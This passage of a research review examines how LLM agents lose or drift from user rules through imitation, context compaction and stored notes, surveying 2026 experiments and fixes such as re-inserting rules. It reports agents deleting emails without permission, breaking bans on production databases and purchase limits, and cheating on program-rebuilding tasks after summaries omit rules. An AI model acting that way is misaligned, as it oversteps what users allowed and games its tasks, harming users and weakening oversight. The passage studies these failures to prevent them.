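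One part of the experiment did control for length. Gamage added either descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools or slightly longer descriptions of 20 bland monitoring tools to the context. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cloud tools raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule by about 13 percentage points, and the bland tools raised it 38 percent as much. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cloud tools raised it by 7 points and the bland tools didn't raise it at all. With 180 reports per condition, the Llama difference could be chance. The Gemini result suggests that content matters as well as length, although descriptions of cloud tools aren't similar to a ban on bullet points in the way ACT-R's account of interference requires.

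The asymmetry also did not appear in a larger, pre-registered replication on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model. At a depth of 10 turns, that model obeyed prohibitions 39 percent of the time and never obeyed requirements. Some of the filler text repeated words from the rules, which makes that result hard to interpret too. For now, the fall from 73 to 33 percent is good evidence that a readable rule can lose its effect during ordinary work, but it doesn't support much of a conclusion about prohibitions in general. None of these experiments tested a rule as consequential as leaving a production database alone.

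### How much imitation explains

Next-token imitation is the simplest alternative to the cognitive theories. On this account, a model drifts because its context contains many examples of a behaviour and it imitates them. This explanation doesn't require activation, goal competition or decay. Where its predictions differ from ACT-R's, the results fit imitation better, though imitation doesn't explain everything.

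| Result | ACT-R | Imitation of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Early values displace the latest value (Chattaraj and Raj) | Predicts competition, but with the latest value ahead | Doesn't say which value should win |
| Past errors cause errors on new sums (Sinha and colleagues) | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
| A wrong count continues from the agent's last answer (Serval) | Allows it if the wrong count is the most active | Predicts it |
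| Longer temporary phases cause more drift (Arike and colleagues) | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Random responses cause drift (Arike and colleagues) | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
| Old trades outweigh a rewritten goal (Menon and colleagues) | Could explain it if past trades reactivate the old goal | Predicts it |
| One prohibition weakens while others hold (Gamage) | Predicts that all should weaken | Can explain it if the model already had the prohibited habit |

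Interference is the best supported of ACT-R's ideas, but the evidence mostly supports the general claim that similar items compete. ACT-R predicts the wrong direction of competition for nearly all the models in the value-recall tests. Those tests also measure whether an agent can recall a value, not whether it acts on it. None of the experiments compared the effects of similar rules and unrelated text on whether an agent keeps to its goal.

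Strengthening is closer to an analogy. Repeated behaviour does seem to become more likely, but examples in the context are enough to explain this, and these experiments don't show a stored goal gaining strength. Even comparing one long detour with four short ones might not distinguish the two explanations, because imitation also predicts more damage from the long one if the model gives more weight to recent examples. A better test would give the subgoal a separate context, as Soar's substates also suggest, and show the agent only the result. If drift then disappears, the visible examples were probably the cause.

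Distance has the weakest support. Arike and colleagues found little drift from distance alone, and Sinha and colleagues found that large models could still add correctly after 100 error-free turns. In Gamage's regression, failures rose with the number of tokens but, controlling for tokens, not with the number of turns. But in a normal run, more tokens also mean more examples and more competing material, so this correlation doesn't show that distance is the cause.

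Imitation doesn't explain why some models resist it. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt a rewritten goal. But it didn't reliably help o1 recall the latest value or Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct an inherited portfolio. GPT-5.1 resisted drift in nearly every trading test, and its training may have contributed as much to this as its ability to think before acting.

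None of these experiments includes a model from the second half of 2026, so they don't show how often the latest agents drift. A newer model may follow its goal perfectly for 30 steps from a clean start. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that researchers would learn more by also giving it a history in which an agent has already drifted from its goal.

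## Experiments on summarising an agent's context

In the experiments so far, the agent could still read its goal when it departed from it. After compaction, it may not be able to, because the scaffold has replaced the history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary omits. If an agent then breaks a rule, researchers can tell goal loss from goal drift by checking whether the summary contains the rule.

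### How a coding agent compacts its history

Most scaffolds compact the context when it is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95 percent of the window, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Others compact at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both policies because waiting lets stale and mistaken text influence many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subgoal and remove information the agent still needs. Developers can also choose the trigger. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the default is 150,000 tokens, according to Amazon's *Compaction*.

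The scaffold then sends the model its history with an instruction to summarise it. The instruction in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is to record what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next, along with "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Anthropic's default prompt is a more general request for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, and doesn't mention constraints.

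Summarisation normally leaves the system prompt unchanged, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way to keep recent turns word for word. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also reloads most of what it loaded at startup and re-reads up to five files. Some scaffolds also clear old tool results. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. Scaffolds usually don't preserve the user's early messages in any of these ways.

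Suppose the coding agent reaches the threshold with one test still failing. Its summary might read: "Two of three tests pass. The third fails because a table lacks a column. Next, add the column and rerun the tests. The settings file has the database addresses." All of this is true and useful. Even if the summary omitted the goal, running the tests would show what remains to be done. But the summary leaves out the user's ban on touching the production database, and no file in the project contains it. The settings file lists the production address next to the test one, so the agent could pick the wrong address and break a rule that is no longer in its context.

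### Removing one rule and restoring it

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this situation with nine scripted tasks. Each task gives the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and ran 189 episodes in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323.

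No model broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of episodes. When Chen never stated the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47 percent, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 4 percent of episodes, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 both did so in 59 percent. Without any rule, DeepSeek took the forbidden action in only 37 percent of episodes, so Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. However, the difference is between 16 and 10 episodes out of 27, which could be chance.

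Another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes included inserted text meant to push the rule out of the summary. In a separate scoring of 81 episodes with ordinary compaction, the agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it, and in 40 percent of the 63 where it didn't.

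A summary that keeps the rule might also be better in other ways, so Chen restored the rule to summaries that lacked it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 percent of the time when it was missing from the summary, but never when it was restored to the same summary or when the model had the full history of 5,900 tokens. The missing rule therefore caused the violations, at least in this model. The history was too short to show whether GLM-5.1 would follow a rule buried in a much longer one.

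Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written. Each figure below is the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from the summaries it wrote itself, since it broke rules about half the time when another model wrote them. The top row suggests that the agent matters too, although Chen infers that only the summariser does. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude, so an agent's own caution seems to matter once the rule is missing.

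That caution depends on what the rule forbids. Five of the tasks used rules that a model could not guess, such as a purchase limit of $100 or a ban on database commands outside one region. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points on average. The other four tasks forbade things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and compaction raised violations by only 6 points. In one of these four, deleting data from a production database, the increase was 14 points. The running example is less safe than that figure suggests, because adding a column to a table is routine work and only the user's instruction makes it wrong on the production database.

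### Side constraints in longer histories

Chen's histories are short compared with those of real agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used histories of about 100,000 tokens to test what they call side constraints, which govern how an agent does its task, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They put one of 15 such constraints in the first user message of 50 histories for each of three settings (chat, tool use and research). GPT-5.4 then judged whether the constraint was in the compacted text. A human annotator agreed with it on all 50 cases they both checked.

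On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived. This average weights eight compaction methods in three settings equally, and individual results range from 0 to 98 percent. Two methods don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost practically every constraint. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on histories of 220,000 tokens, and it kept about half of the constraints.

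Much of the variation came from the summary prompt. In the research setting, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26 percent of constraints with Anthropic's default prompt and 98 percent with the prompt from another scaffold, Pi. Pi's prompt reserves a heading for constraints and preferences. In the chat setting, the same change reduced retention from 28 to 7 percent. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser has some reason to treat an instruction from the first one as expired, even though the constraint was worded to apply for the rest of the session.

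These experiments are also relevant to ACT-R, in which recent and frequent use makes a memory easier to retrieve. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 percent of constraints from the first user turn, 57 percent from the middle one and 80 percent from the last. Repeating a constraint also improved retention, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Both results agree with ACT-R's base-level equation. The position effect is the reverse of the one in the value-recall tests, where most models recalled the earliest item best. Wang and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that models carry out an instruction such as "summarise this" best on text that is close to it. When they halved the length of the history, retention of first-turn constraints rose from 36 to 59 percent, while retention of last-turn constraints barely changed. Both explanations predict this, but an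 experiment that kept the distance constant and varied the topic of the intervening text would help to distinguish them.

Much of gpt-oss-120b's failure was goal drift that had nothing to do with compaction. Wang and colleagues asked the model to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that didn't. In the tool-use setting, it chose the obedient action 46 percent of the time without any constraint and only 65 percent of the time with the constraint at the start of the full history. With a summary the model had written using the Anthropic prompt, the figure was 59 percent. It rose to 98 percent when the constraint came directly after the summary.

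Compaction did more damage when the model could write its own reply or call a tool than when it answered multiple-choice questions, which may therefore understate the harm. On the six constraints suited to the freer format, compliance fell from 73 percent with the full history to 32 percent after compaction, close to the 28 percent measured without any constraint.

Wang and colleagues also gave an agent a mailbox to tidy, modelled on a reported incident with a real inbox. The user asked for suggestions of what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

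### Summaries of summaries

A long run may go through many compactions, each working from the previous summary. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, simulated this with 20 sets of instructions developers had published for their coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Code's compaction command, had to halve the text in each round and keep every safety rule and command verbatim. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10 percent remained.

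The total amount of compression, rather than its repetition, could explain most of the fall. Five halvings leave about 3 percent of the original text, and a single compression to 10 percent kept only 24 percent of the rules. If every round had kept 53 percent of the remaining rules, as the first did, 4 percent would have survived all five. More than that survived, so later rounds, if anything, lost a smaller share of the remaining rules than the first. A fair test of repetition would compare one compression with several that end at the same length.

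Two features of the method also make the result worse than a Claude Code user would see. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded its budget before scoring it, so a rule near the end could be lost even though the model had copied it. Claude Code also reloads most startup instructions from disk after compaction, so rules in those files don't depend on the summary. The experiment is more relevant to rules that a user types into the conversation, which have no other copy.

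### Frontier models on long tasks

Salle and colleagues asked whether any of this matters for capable models doing realistic work. They ran models in the OpenCode scaffold on three kinds of task: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from a copy that the agent could run but not read, and training a small language model. They mainly compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, with the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000. The scaffold compacted the context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude averaged about 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Codex about 28. At the highest, each model averaged two or fewer.

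The two newer models' scores barely changed. Codex's score on reproducing papers rose from 0.38 at the lowest threshold to about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its scores on rebuilding programs stayed flat. Salle and colleagues used only three papers and two programs, and ran each twice per setting, so they could have missed a modest effect. The training results varied too much to show anything.

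*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports worse results. It uses tasks that an agent reliably completed before compaction. After a model had compressed the context to 10 percent of its length, the agent completed only 46 to 68.5 percent of them, depending on the model. Compaction therefore does not always leave frontier models' scores flat. Scores may have held up in Salle and colleagues' tasks because the agent's progress is in files that it can read again.

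The rules fared worse than the scores. In the task of rebuilding a program, the first user message gave three rules against cheating, which were not repeated: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. OpenCode's prompt had included an explicit instruction to record constraints. A human who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the judge model, and where they disagreed, the judge had usually been too lenient.

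Once a summary omits a rule, the next summary has nothing to copy it from, so losses accumulate. But part of the rise probably comes from a changing mix of models. On average, Claude's summaries omitted 0.51 rules out of three, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Codex's omitted 2.73. Claude also compacted much less often, so by the tenth compaction most of the remaining runs would have come from the other two models.

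Salle and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, to study a setting in which users keep adding instructions. In 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they found 269 constraints that still applied, and the next summary preserved 81 percent of them. The summaries omitted 6 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They omitted 36 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37 percent of scope limits, such as not touching a certain file or the production database.

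### Do agents break the rules their summaries omit?

In their main text, Salle and colleagues report that cheating began before the first compaction and that lost rules therefore can't explain its onset. Their detailed counts support this for Claude, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, but not for the GPT models. GPT-5.4 broke a rule that early in only 1 of its 11 cheating runs, and Codex did so in none of its 10. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary that omitted the broken rule.

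That timing proves little by itself. The GPT models' summaries omitted most of the rules at almost every compaction, so the rule would probably have been missing whenever these models cheated. Salle and colleagues therefore took the runs with no early violation and followed each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 omitted rules (0.6 percent) and 3 of 1,040 retained ones (0.3 percent). In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that came up again, and 26 of the 137 retained ones. Both differences suggest that losing rules does harm, but either could be due to chance.

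These rates are much lower than Chen's 40 percent, mainly because Chen asked for the forbidden action right after compaction, whereas in ordinary work the occasion may never arise. Half of the constraints missing from the SWE-chat summaries never came up again. Chen's result is the better estimate of what happens when an agent that has lost a rule is asked to do something the rule forbids. For how often losing a rule leads to a violation in a normal run, Salle and colleagues' result is the better estimate. Chen's matters more for the database rule, since one mistake is enough to do the damage.

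### Why the retention rates differ so much

| Experiment | Where the rule was | Compression | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Short scripted session | To a tight word limit | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | First message of a long history | About 182 to 1 at 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Agent instructions | 2 to 1 in each round | 53%, then 10% after five rounds |
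| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding programs | First message of a long run | Set by the model's summary | 69%, then 36% after ten compactions |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | User messages throughout | Set by the model's summary | 81% |

How many rules survive a summary depends heavily on the model. With the same scaffold, prompt and tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83 percent of the anti-cheating rules per summary, GPT-5.4 kept 41 percent and Codex 9 percent. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models with public weights, which partly explains their low average. But a larger model doesn't always keep more rules. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, the large Claude Opus 4.7 kept no more than the small GPT-5.4-nano.

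Compression matters about as much. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent. Wang and colleagues' summaries were only a few hundred tokens long whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. With 10,000-token histories, the best methods kept about 90 percent of constraints in the tool-use setting.

Summaries also favour some kinds of content. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' first round, Sonnet 4.6 kept 83 percent of commands and procedures but only 53 percent of safety rules, although the prompt asked for both. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that most models kept 92 to 100 percent of the values they had computed. An agent needs a number or a test command to take the next step, but needs a prohibition only if that step would break it. Salle and colleagues suggest that models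 drop constraints first because they write summaries with the next steps in mind. These results fit that explanation, although nobody has tested it directly.

Differences between judges are too small to explain the whole range. With a second judge, the measured loss in the SWE-chat sessions rose from 19 to 24.5 percent. Chen's judges agreed with each other in only 62 to 83 percent of cases, and there were no human labels to check them against, so the 22 percent in the table is rough. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested for a rule's key words, but human annotators found that some rules that passed had lost an important qualifier. For example, "never change the production database" could become "be careful with the production database" and still pass.

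### Can a file bring the rule back?

ACT-R predicts that an agent will remember a suspended goal only when something in its surroundings points to it. After compaction, an LLM agent's surroundings are its summary, its files and the output of its tools, so we would expect it to recover whatever its files point to and lose the rest. Salle and colleagues make much the same distinction without referring to ACT-R. They call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the objective is fixed and the work is on disk. Instructions about conduct, they argue, exist only in the conversation.

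Codex's scores fit this account, since they held steady on rebuilding programs, where nearly everything the agent needs is in files. The SWE-chat result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures what the summary contains before the agent has reopened any file. Feature requirements did well because the summariser kept them, which doesn't show whether an agent would have recovered them from the code.

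Another of Salle and colleagues' conditions comes closer to a test. Before each compaction, the scaffold saved the entire history to a file and included the file's location in the summary. Agents could therefore recover everything, yet no model's scores improved, and Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible explanation, from ACT-R, is that a stored copy doesn't help without a cue to look for it. Li and Laird's delivery robot had the same difficulty with forgotten goals. However, the scores of Claude and GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, since compaction had hardly lowered them. Salle and colleagues also don't report whether the file helped agents obey the rules.

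In Claude Code, a user can create something like a deliberate cue by tying a rule to a file path. The scaffold then loads the rule whenever the agent reads a matching file. After compaction, the rule is missing from the context until the agent reads a matching file again, according to claudefa.st, a guide to the tool. If the user ties the database rule to the settings file, opening that file reloads the rule. But if the summary already contains the production address, the agent has no need to open the file, so the rule stays out of its context.

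Only part of the prediction is specific to ACT-R. In ACT-R, a forgotten goal is still in memory, and the right cue can revive it. After compaction, the word "prod" in a command can't revive a sentence that the scaffold has deleted, and any theory would predict that a rule without a surviving copy is lost. ACT-R's less obvious prediction is about rules that do have a copy. To test it, researchers could store the database rule in a file for two groups of agents, leave it out of both groups' summaries, and put a pointer to the file next to the production address for only one group. ACT-R predicts that this group will break the rule much less often. None of these experiments made that comparison, so the priming prediction is plausible but largely untested.

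Soar's account of justifications applies to facts that are kept without the evidence for them. An agent with such a fact can only trust it or redo the work that produced it. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code's summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and later sessions accepted them. *Same Context, Different Agents* reports the opposite problem, in which agents often re-checked values that were still in their memory. With one memory-rewriting scaffold, 42 percent of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls, while none of its runs without the scaffold did.

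### Re-inserting the rule after each summary

The simplest fix is for the scaffold to store the user's rules separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell to zero in all seven models, and each compaction used about 47 extra tokens. The fix also worked with 15 unrelated rules alongside the relevant one. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history. This may be because a rule is easier to apply correctly when it is stated close to the request.

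Unlike Chen's scaffold, a real one has to identify which sentence is the rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list. The list kept over 90 percent of constraints in each of the three settings. Placing it after the summary raised obedience from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Adding an instruction to the summary prompt to preserve constraints helped much less, raising retention in the chat setting to 38 percent at best.

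Safety rules are harder for models to recognise when they are phrased as facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a scaffold that labels safety rules in advance and copies them unchanged, which kept 96 percent of them through five rounds. When they tested recognition, GPT-5.4-mini identified every rule phrased as a command but only 62 percent of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking instead whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence raised the figure for facts to 90 percent. A coding agent's user might likewise write "the production database has no backup" and expect the agent to infer the rule.

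Re-inserting a dropped rule can also fail when the summary has changed the goal. In Wang and colleagues' mailbox experiment, restating the constraint after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one session they describe, the summary had turned the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. A restated ban then conflicts with a false account of what the user asked for. Keeping the user's original request word for word, along with the rule, would address both problems. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes a scaffold that does something similar. It preserves the user's turns and first discards steps whose effects are already in the agent's files.

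## Experiments on notes and lessons kept between tasks

Compaction can remove a rule while a job is still running. When notes are kept after the job, the opposite risk is that an agent may act next month on one it should have discarded, such as the misleading "database changes approved". Some agents save raw records of what they did, while others save lessons (written advice) or skills (written procedures) that a model draws from those records.

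### Choosing which notes to read

A large store doesn't fit in the context window, so the scaffold has to select from it. Many scaffolds follow Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a village in which language models played the villagers. As Wray and colleagues describe it, the scaffold ranked memories by recency, by importance as the model judged it, and by relevance to the current situation. The simplest version is a sum:

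score = recency + importance + similarity

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency typically shrinks by a fixed proportion for every hour since the last retrieval. Similarity measures how closely the note's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, matches the situation's. The scaffold then inserts the few notes with the highest scores.

| Part of the score | Nearest part of ACT-R | What the score lacks |
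|---|---|---|
| Recency | Base-level activation | The number of earlier uses |
| Importance | None | Any correction from later results |
| Similarity | Links from present cues | A penalty for cues that point to many notes |
| Taking the top few | Retrieval threshold | The possibility of retrieving nothing |

Suppose the agent has read one note every day for 50 days, most recently yesterday, and another note only once, also yesterday. The two notes have equal recency scores, but in ACT-R, with the usual decay rate, the first note's activation is about 2.5 units higher, which is a large advantage. Neither system has a term for whether a note is still true.

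The missing penalty for overloaded cues can matter a great deal. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, searched 40 documents in ten groups of four. Documents in the same group were nearly identical but gave different values. Similarity search ranked the right document first 20 percent of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. When the scaffold also measured the candidates' average similarity to each other, and looked up exact names if it was above 0.85, it found the right document every time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes when 1,000 easily confused facts were in its context. Each fact had a unique combination of names, whereas in the value-recall tests one category had many values. In this experiment, ACT-R's account of interference fits the search better than it fits the model's reading of its context.

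### Copying past work and its mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents use the records they retrieve from memory. One agent wrote code to query health records, another planned routes for a simulated car, and a third classified network attacks. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

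This helps only if the stored output was good. Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed store of correct examples with three ways of adding the agent's own work:

| What the scaffold stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

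To isolate the effect of errors, they reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one. The agents immediately did better. When the scaffold stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew over the run, so the errors themselves were harmful. This looks like the imitation that Sinha and colleagues found within a single context, except that stored examples carry it from one task to the next. Explaining it doesn't require memories that gain strength with use, as they do in ACT-R.

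Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which a faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, the scaffold records those actions, and the model later draws the same lesson from the record. Deleting a bad lesson may therefore not be enough to stop it. In most of six settings, they found that lessons descended from apparently harmful ones were more often harmful. But they labelled a lesson harmful if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the lesson, and those tasks may have been harder, so the loop is plausible but not established by this evidence.

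### When a model rewrites its own notes

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its entire store after each task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. In one update, the store collapsed from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model had scored without any store. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often stores collapse.

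Repeated summarising causes more gradual losses. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Of these constraints, 91 percent survived one round of summarising, 62 percent survived two, and 46 percent survived three. As in Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, the text also got shorter, from a ninth of its original length to a thirty-first.

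Zahn and Chana also had Claude compress 2,000 drug measurements into about 3,000 characters, after which it answered 8 of 20 questions correctly. They conclude that 40 percent of the facts survived, but that would be 800 measurements, which can't fit in 3,000 characters, so the true share must be much lower. Claude admitted that it didn't know the other 12 answers, whereas it carried on confidently with the usual defaults when it lost the constraints.

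Repeated summarising preserves some kinds of memory better than others. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62 percent of general knowledge remained after three cycles of summarising, compared with 36 percent of corrections to procedures and 32 percent of facts about particular events. Training the model's weights on the same material preserved 94, 75 and 78 percent respectively. Training is closer to Soar's chunking, in that the agent doesn't have to reread what it has learned.

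The losses above could reflect too little space or poor source material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ruled out the second explanation by giving GPT-5.4 correct solutions to learn from. They used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory, and it still did when it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 53 percent by the tenth round.

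Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved makes some decline likely by chance. A repeat with 33 puzzles is more informative because it also compares early and late lessons. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lessons and 38.5 percent after ten. The drop after one round is small enough to be chance, but the way the puzzles were chosen doesn't affect the fall between rounds one and ten.

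Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Most of the damage seems to occur when the model bases new lessons on flawed old ones, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging step. In its experiments, banning rewriting alone gained 7 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20.

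### Lessons without their conditions

Soar predicts that an agent will over-apply a lesson if it stores the lesson without the conditions that made it work. Several of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' results resemble this. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up and placing objects misled the agent on a task where it had to clean the object first. On a series of 15 simulated science tasks, a store that combined lessons from every task gained overgeneral ones about five times as fast as stores built for one task at a time. A model judged which lessons were overgeneral, so the ratio is rough.

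In a shopping task, an agent's success rate rose after one lesson was removed from its store. The lesson had encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the item. This shows that a single bad lesson can do harm, but not that the harm occurred because the lesson lacked a condition.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested matched pairs of skills, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule for the same kind of job. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 percent of the time without skills, 40 percent with the correct ones and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. It completed only about one task fewer with the incorrect skills than with none. The model may have ignored many of them, or they may have concerned tasks it would have failed anyway. A correct rule with a missing condition could be more dangerous because it is more believable. None of these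 experiments gave agents the same lesson with and without its condition, which would have tested the prediction directly.

### Beliefs that outlive their grounds

Soar withdraws a conclusion when the facts supporting it change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing directly whether LLM agents do the same. In each of its 400 scenarios, something a user says makes an earlier belief out of date without explicitly contradicting it. Sometimes the new remark concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other cases it undermines a different belief, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Soar's justifications are meant to handle the second type.

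The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these shares of correct responses:

| Request | The same fact changed | A supporting fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old belief still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| Help with something the change affects | 71% | 55% |
| Help that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% |

The pattern agrees with Soar's prediction. Gemini identified most changes when asked directly, but it was less reliable at acting on them and at working out what they implied for other beliefs. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 percent across the six conditions. Some of the scenarios are debatable, though. In one, a user who has settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. The test also covers beliefs about people's lives, whereas the prediction was mainly about an agent's own plans.

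When LightMem, a memory system, received new evidence, the old belief was among its three closest matches 60.5 percent of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those beliefs for revision. Chao and colleagues built a system that decides whether to keep, replace or retire related beliefs whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. The system scored 32 and 43 percent at applying a change nobody had mentioned, and did much better at rejecting false assumptions.

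A scaffold can also record what each belief depends on. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents with such records were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything, and they made 37 percent fewer checks. The method works only for reasons that the agent writes down. *PACMI* (2026) applies the same idea to notes in ordinary language, but people supplied the links between them. Soar gets those links automatically from the rules that fired.

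In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current value from an authoritative source alongside an outdated note. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed the note when it was plainly old, but always followed it when the researchers made it look newer and otherwise more credible. In a separate test, dating the note just one day later than the current value caused most of the effect, and later dates added little. In ACT-R, recency makes a memory easier to retrieve by degrees, but these models seem to have treated the later date as evidence that the note was true. A scaffold that redates a note whenever it rewrites it could therefore make an old fact more persuasive.

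All of these errors arise without an attacker, but outsiders can also plant false memories deliberately.

### When a larger store stops helping

Soar's developers expect the utility problem to return in LLM agents: performance will rise as agents add lessons, then eventually fall. Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly found this rise and fall. In the shopping task, success fell from 64 percent with lessons from 8 examples to 20 percent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. They also let coding agents manage their own notes over 400 steps of puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 percent without memory, peaked at 58 and ended at 48, still above its score without memory.

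This only resembles the prediction that performance should fall even if every lesson is correct, because here the lessons also got worse as they accumulated. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length alone did not cause the decline.

Experiments on skill libraries better separate the effects of quantity and quality. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) asked GPT models to choose the right skill from synthetic libraries of different sizes. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that they chose correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78 percent with 128 and 64 percent with 256. The experiment directly tests whether more skills make selection harder, but not whether the agent completes less work.

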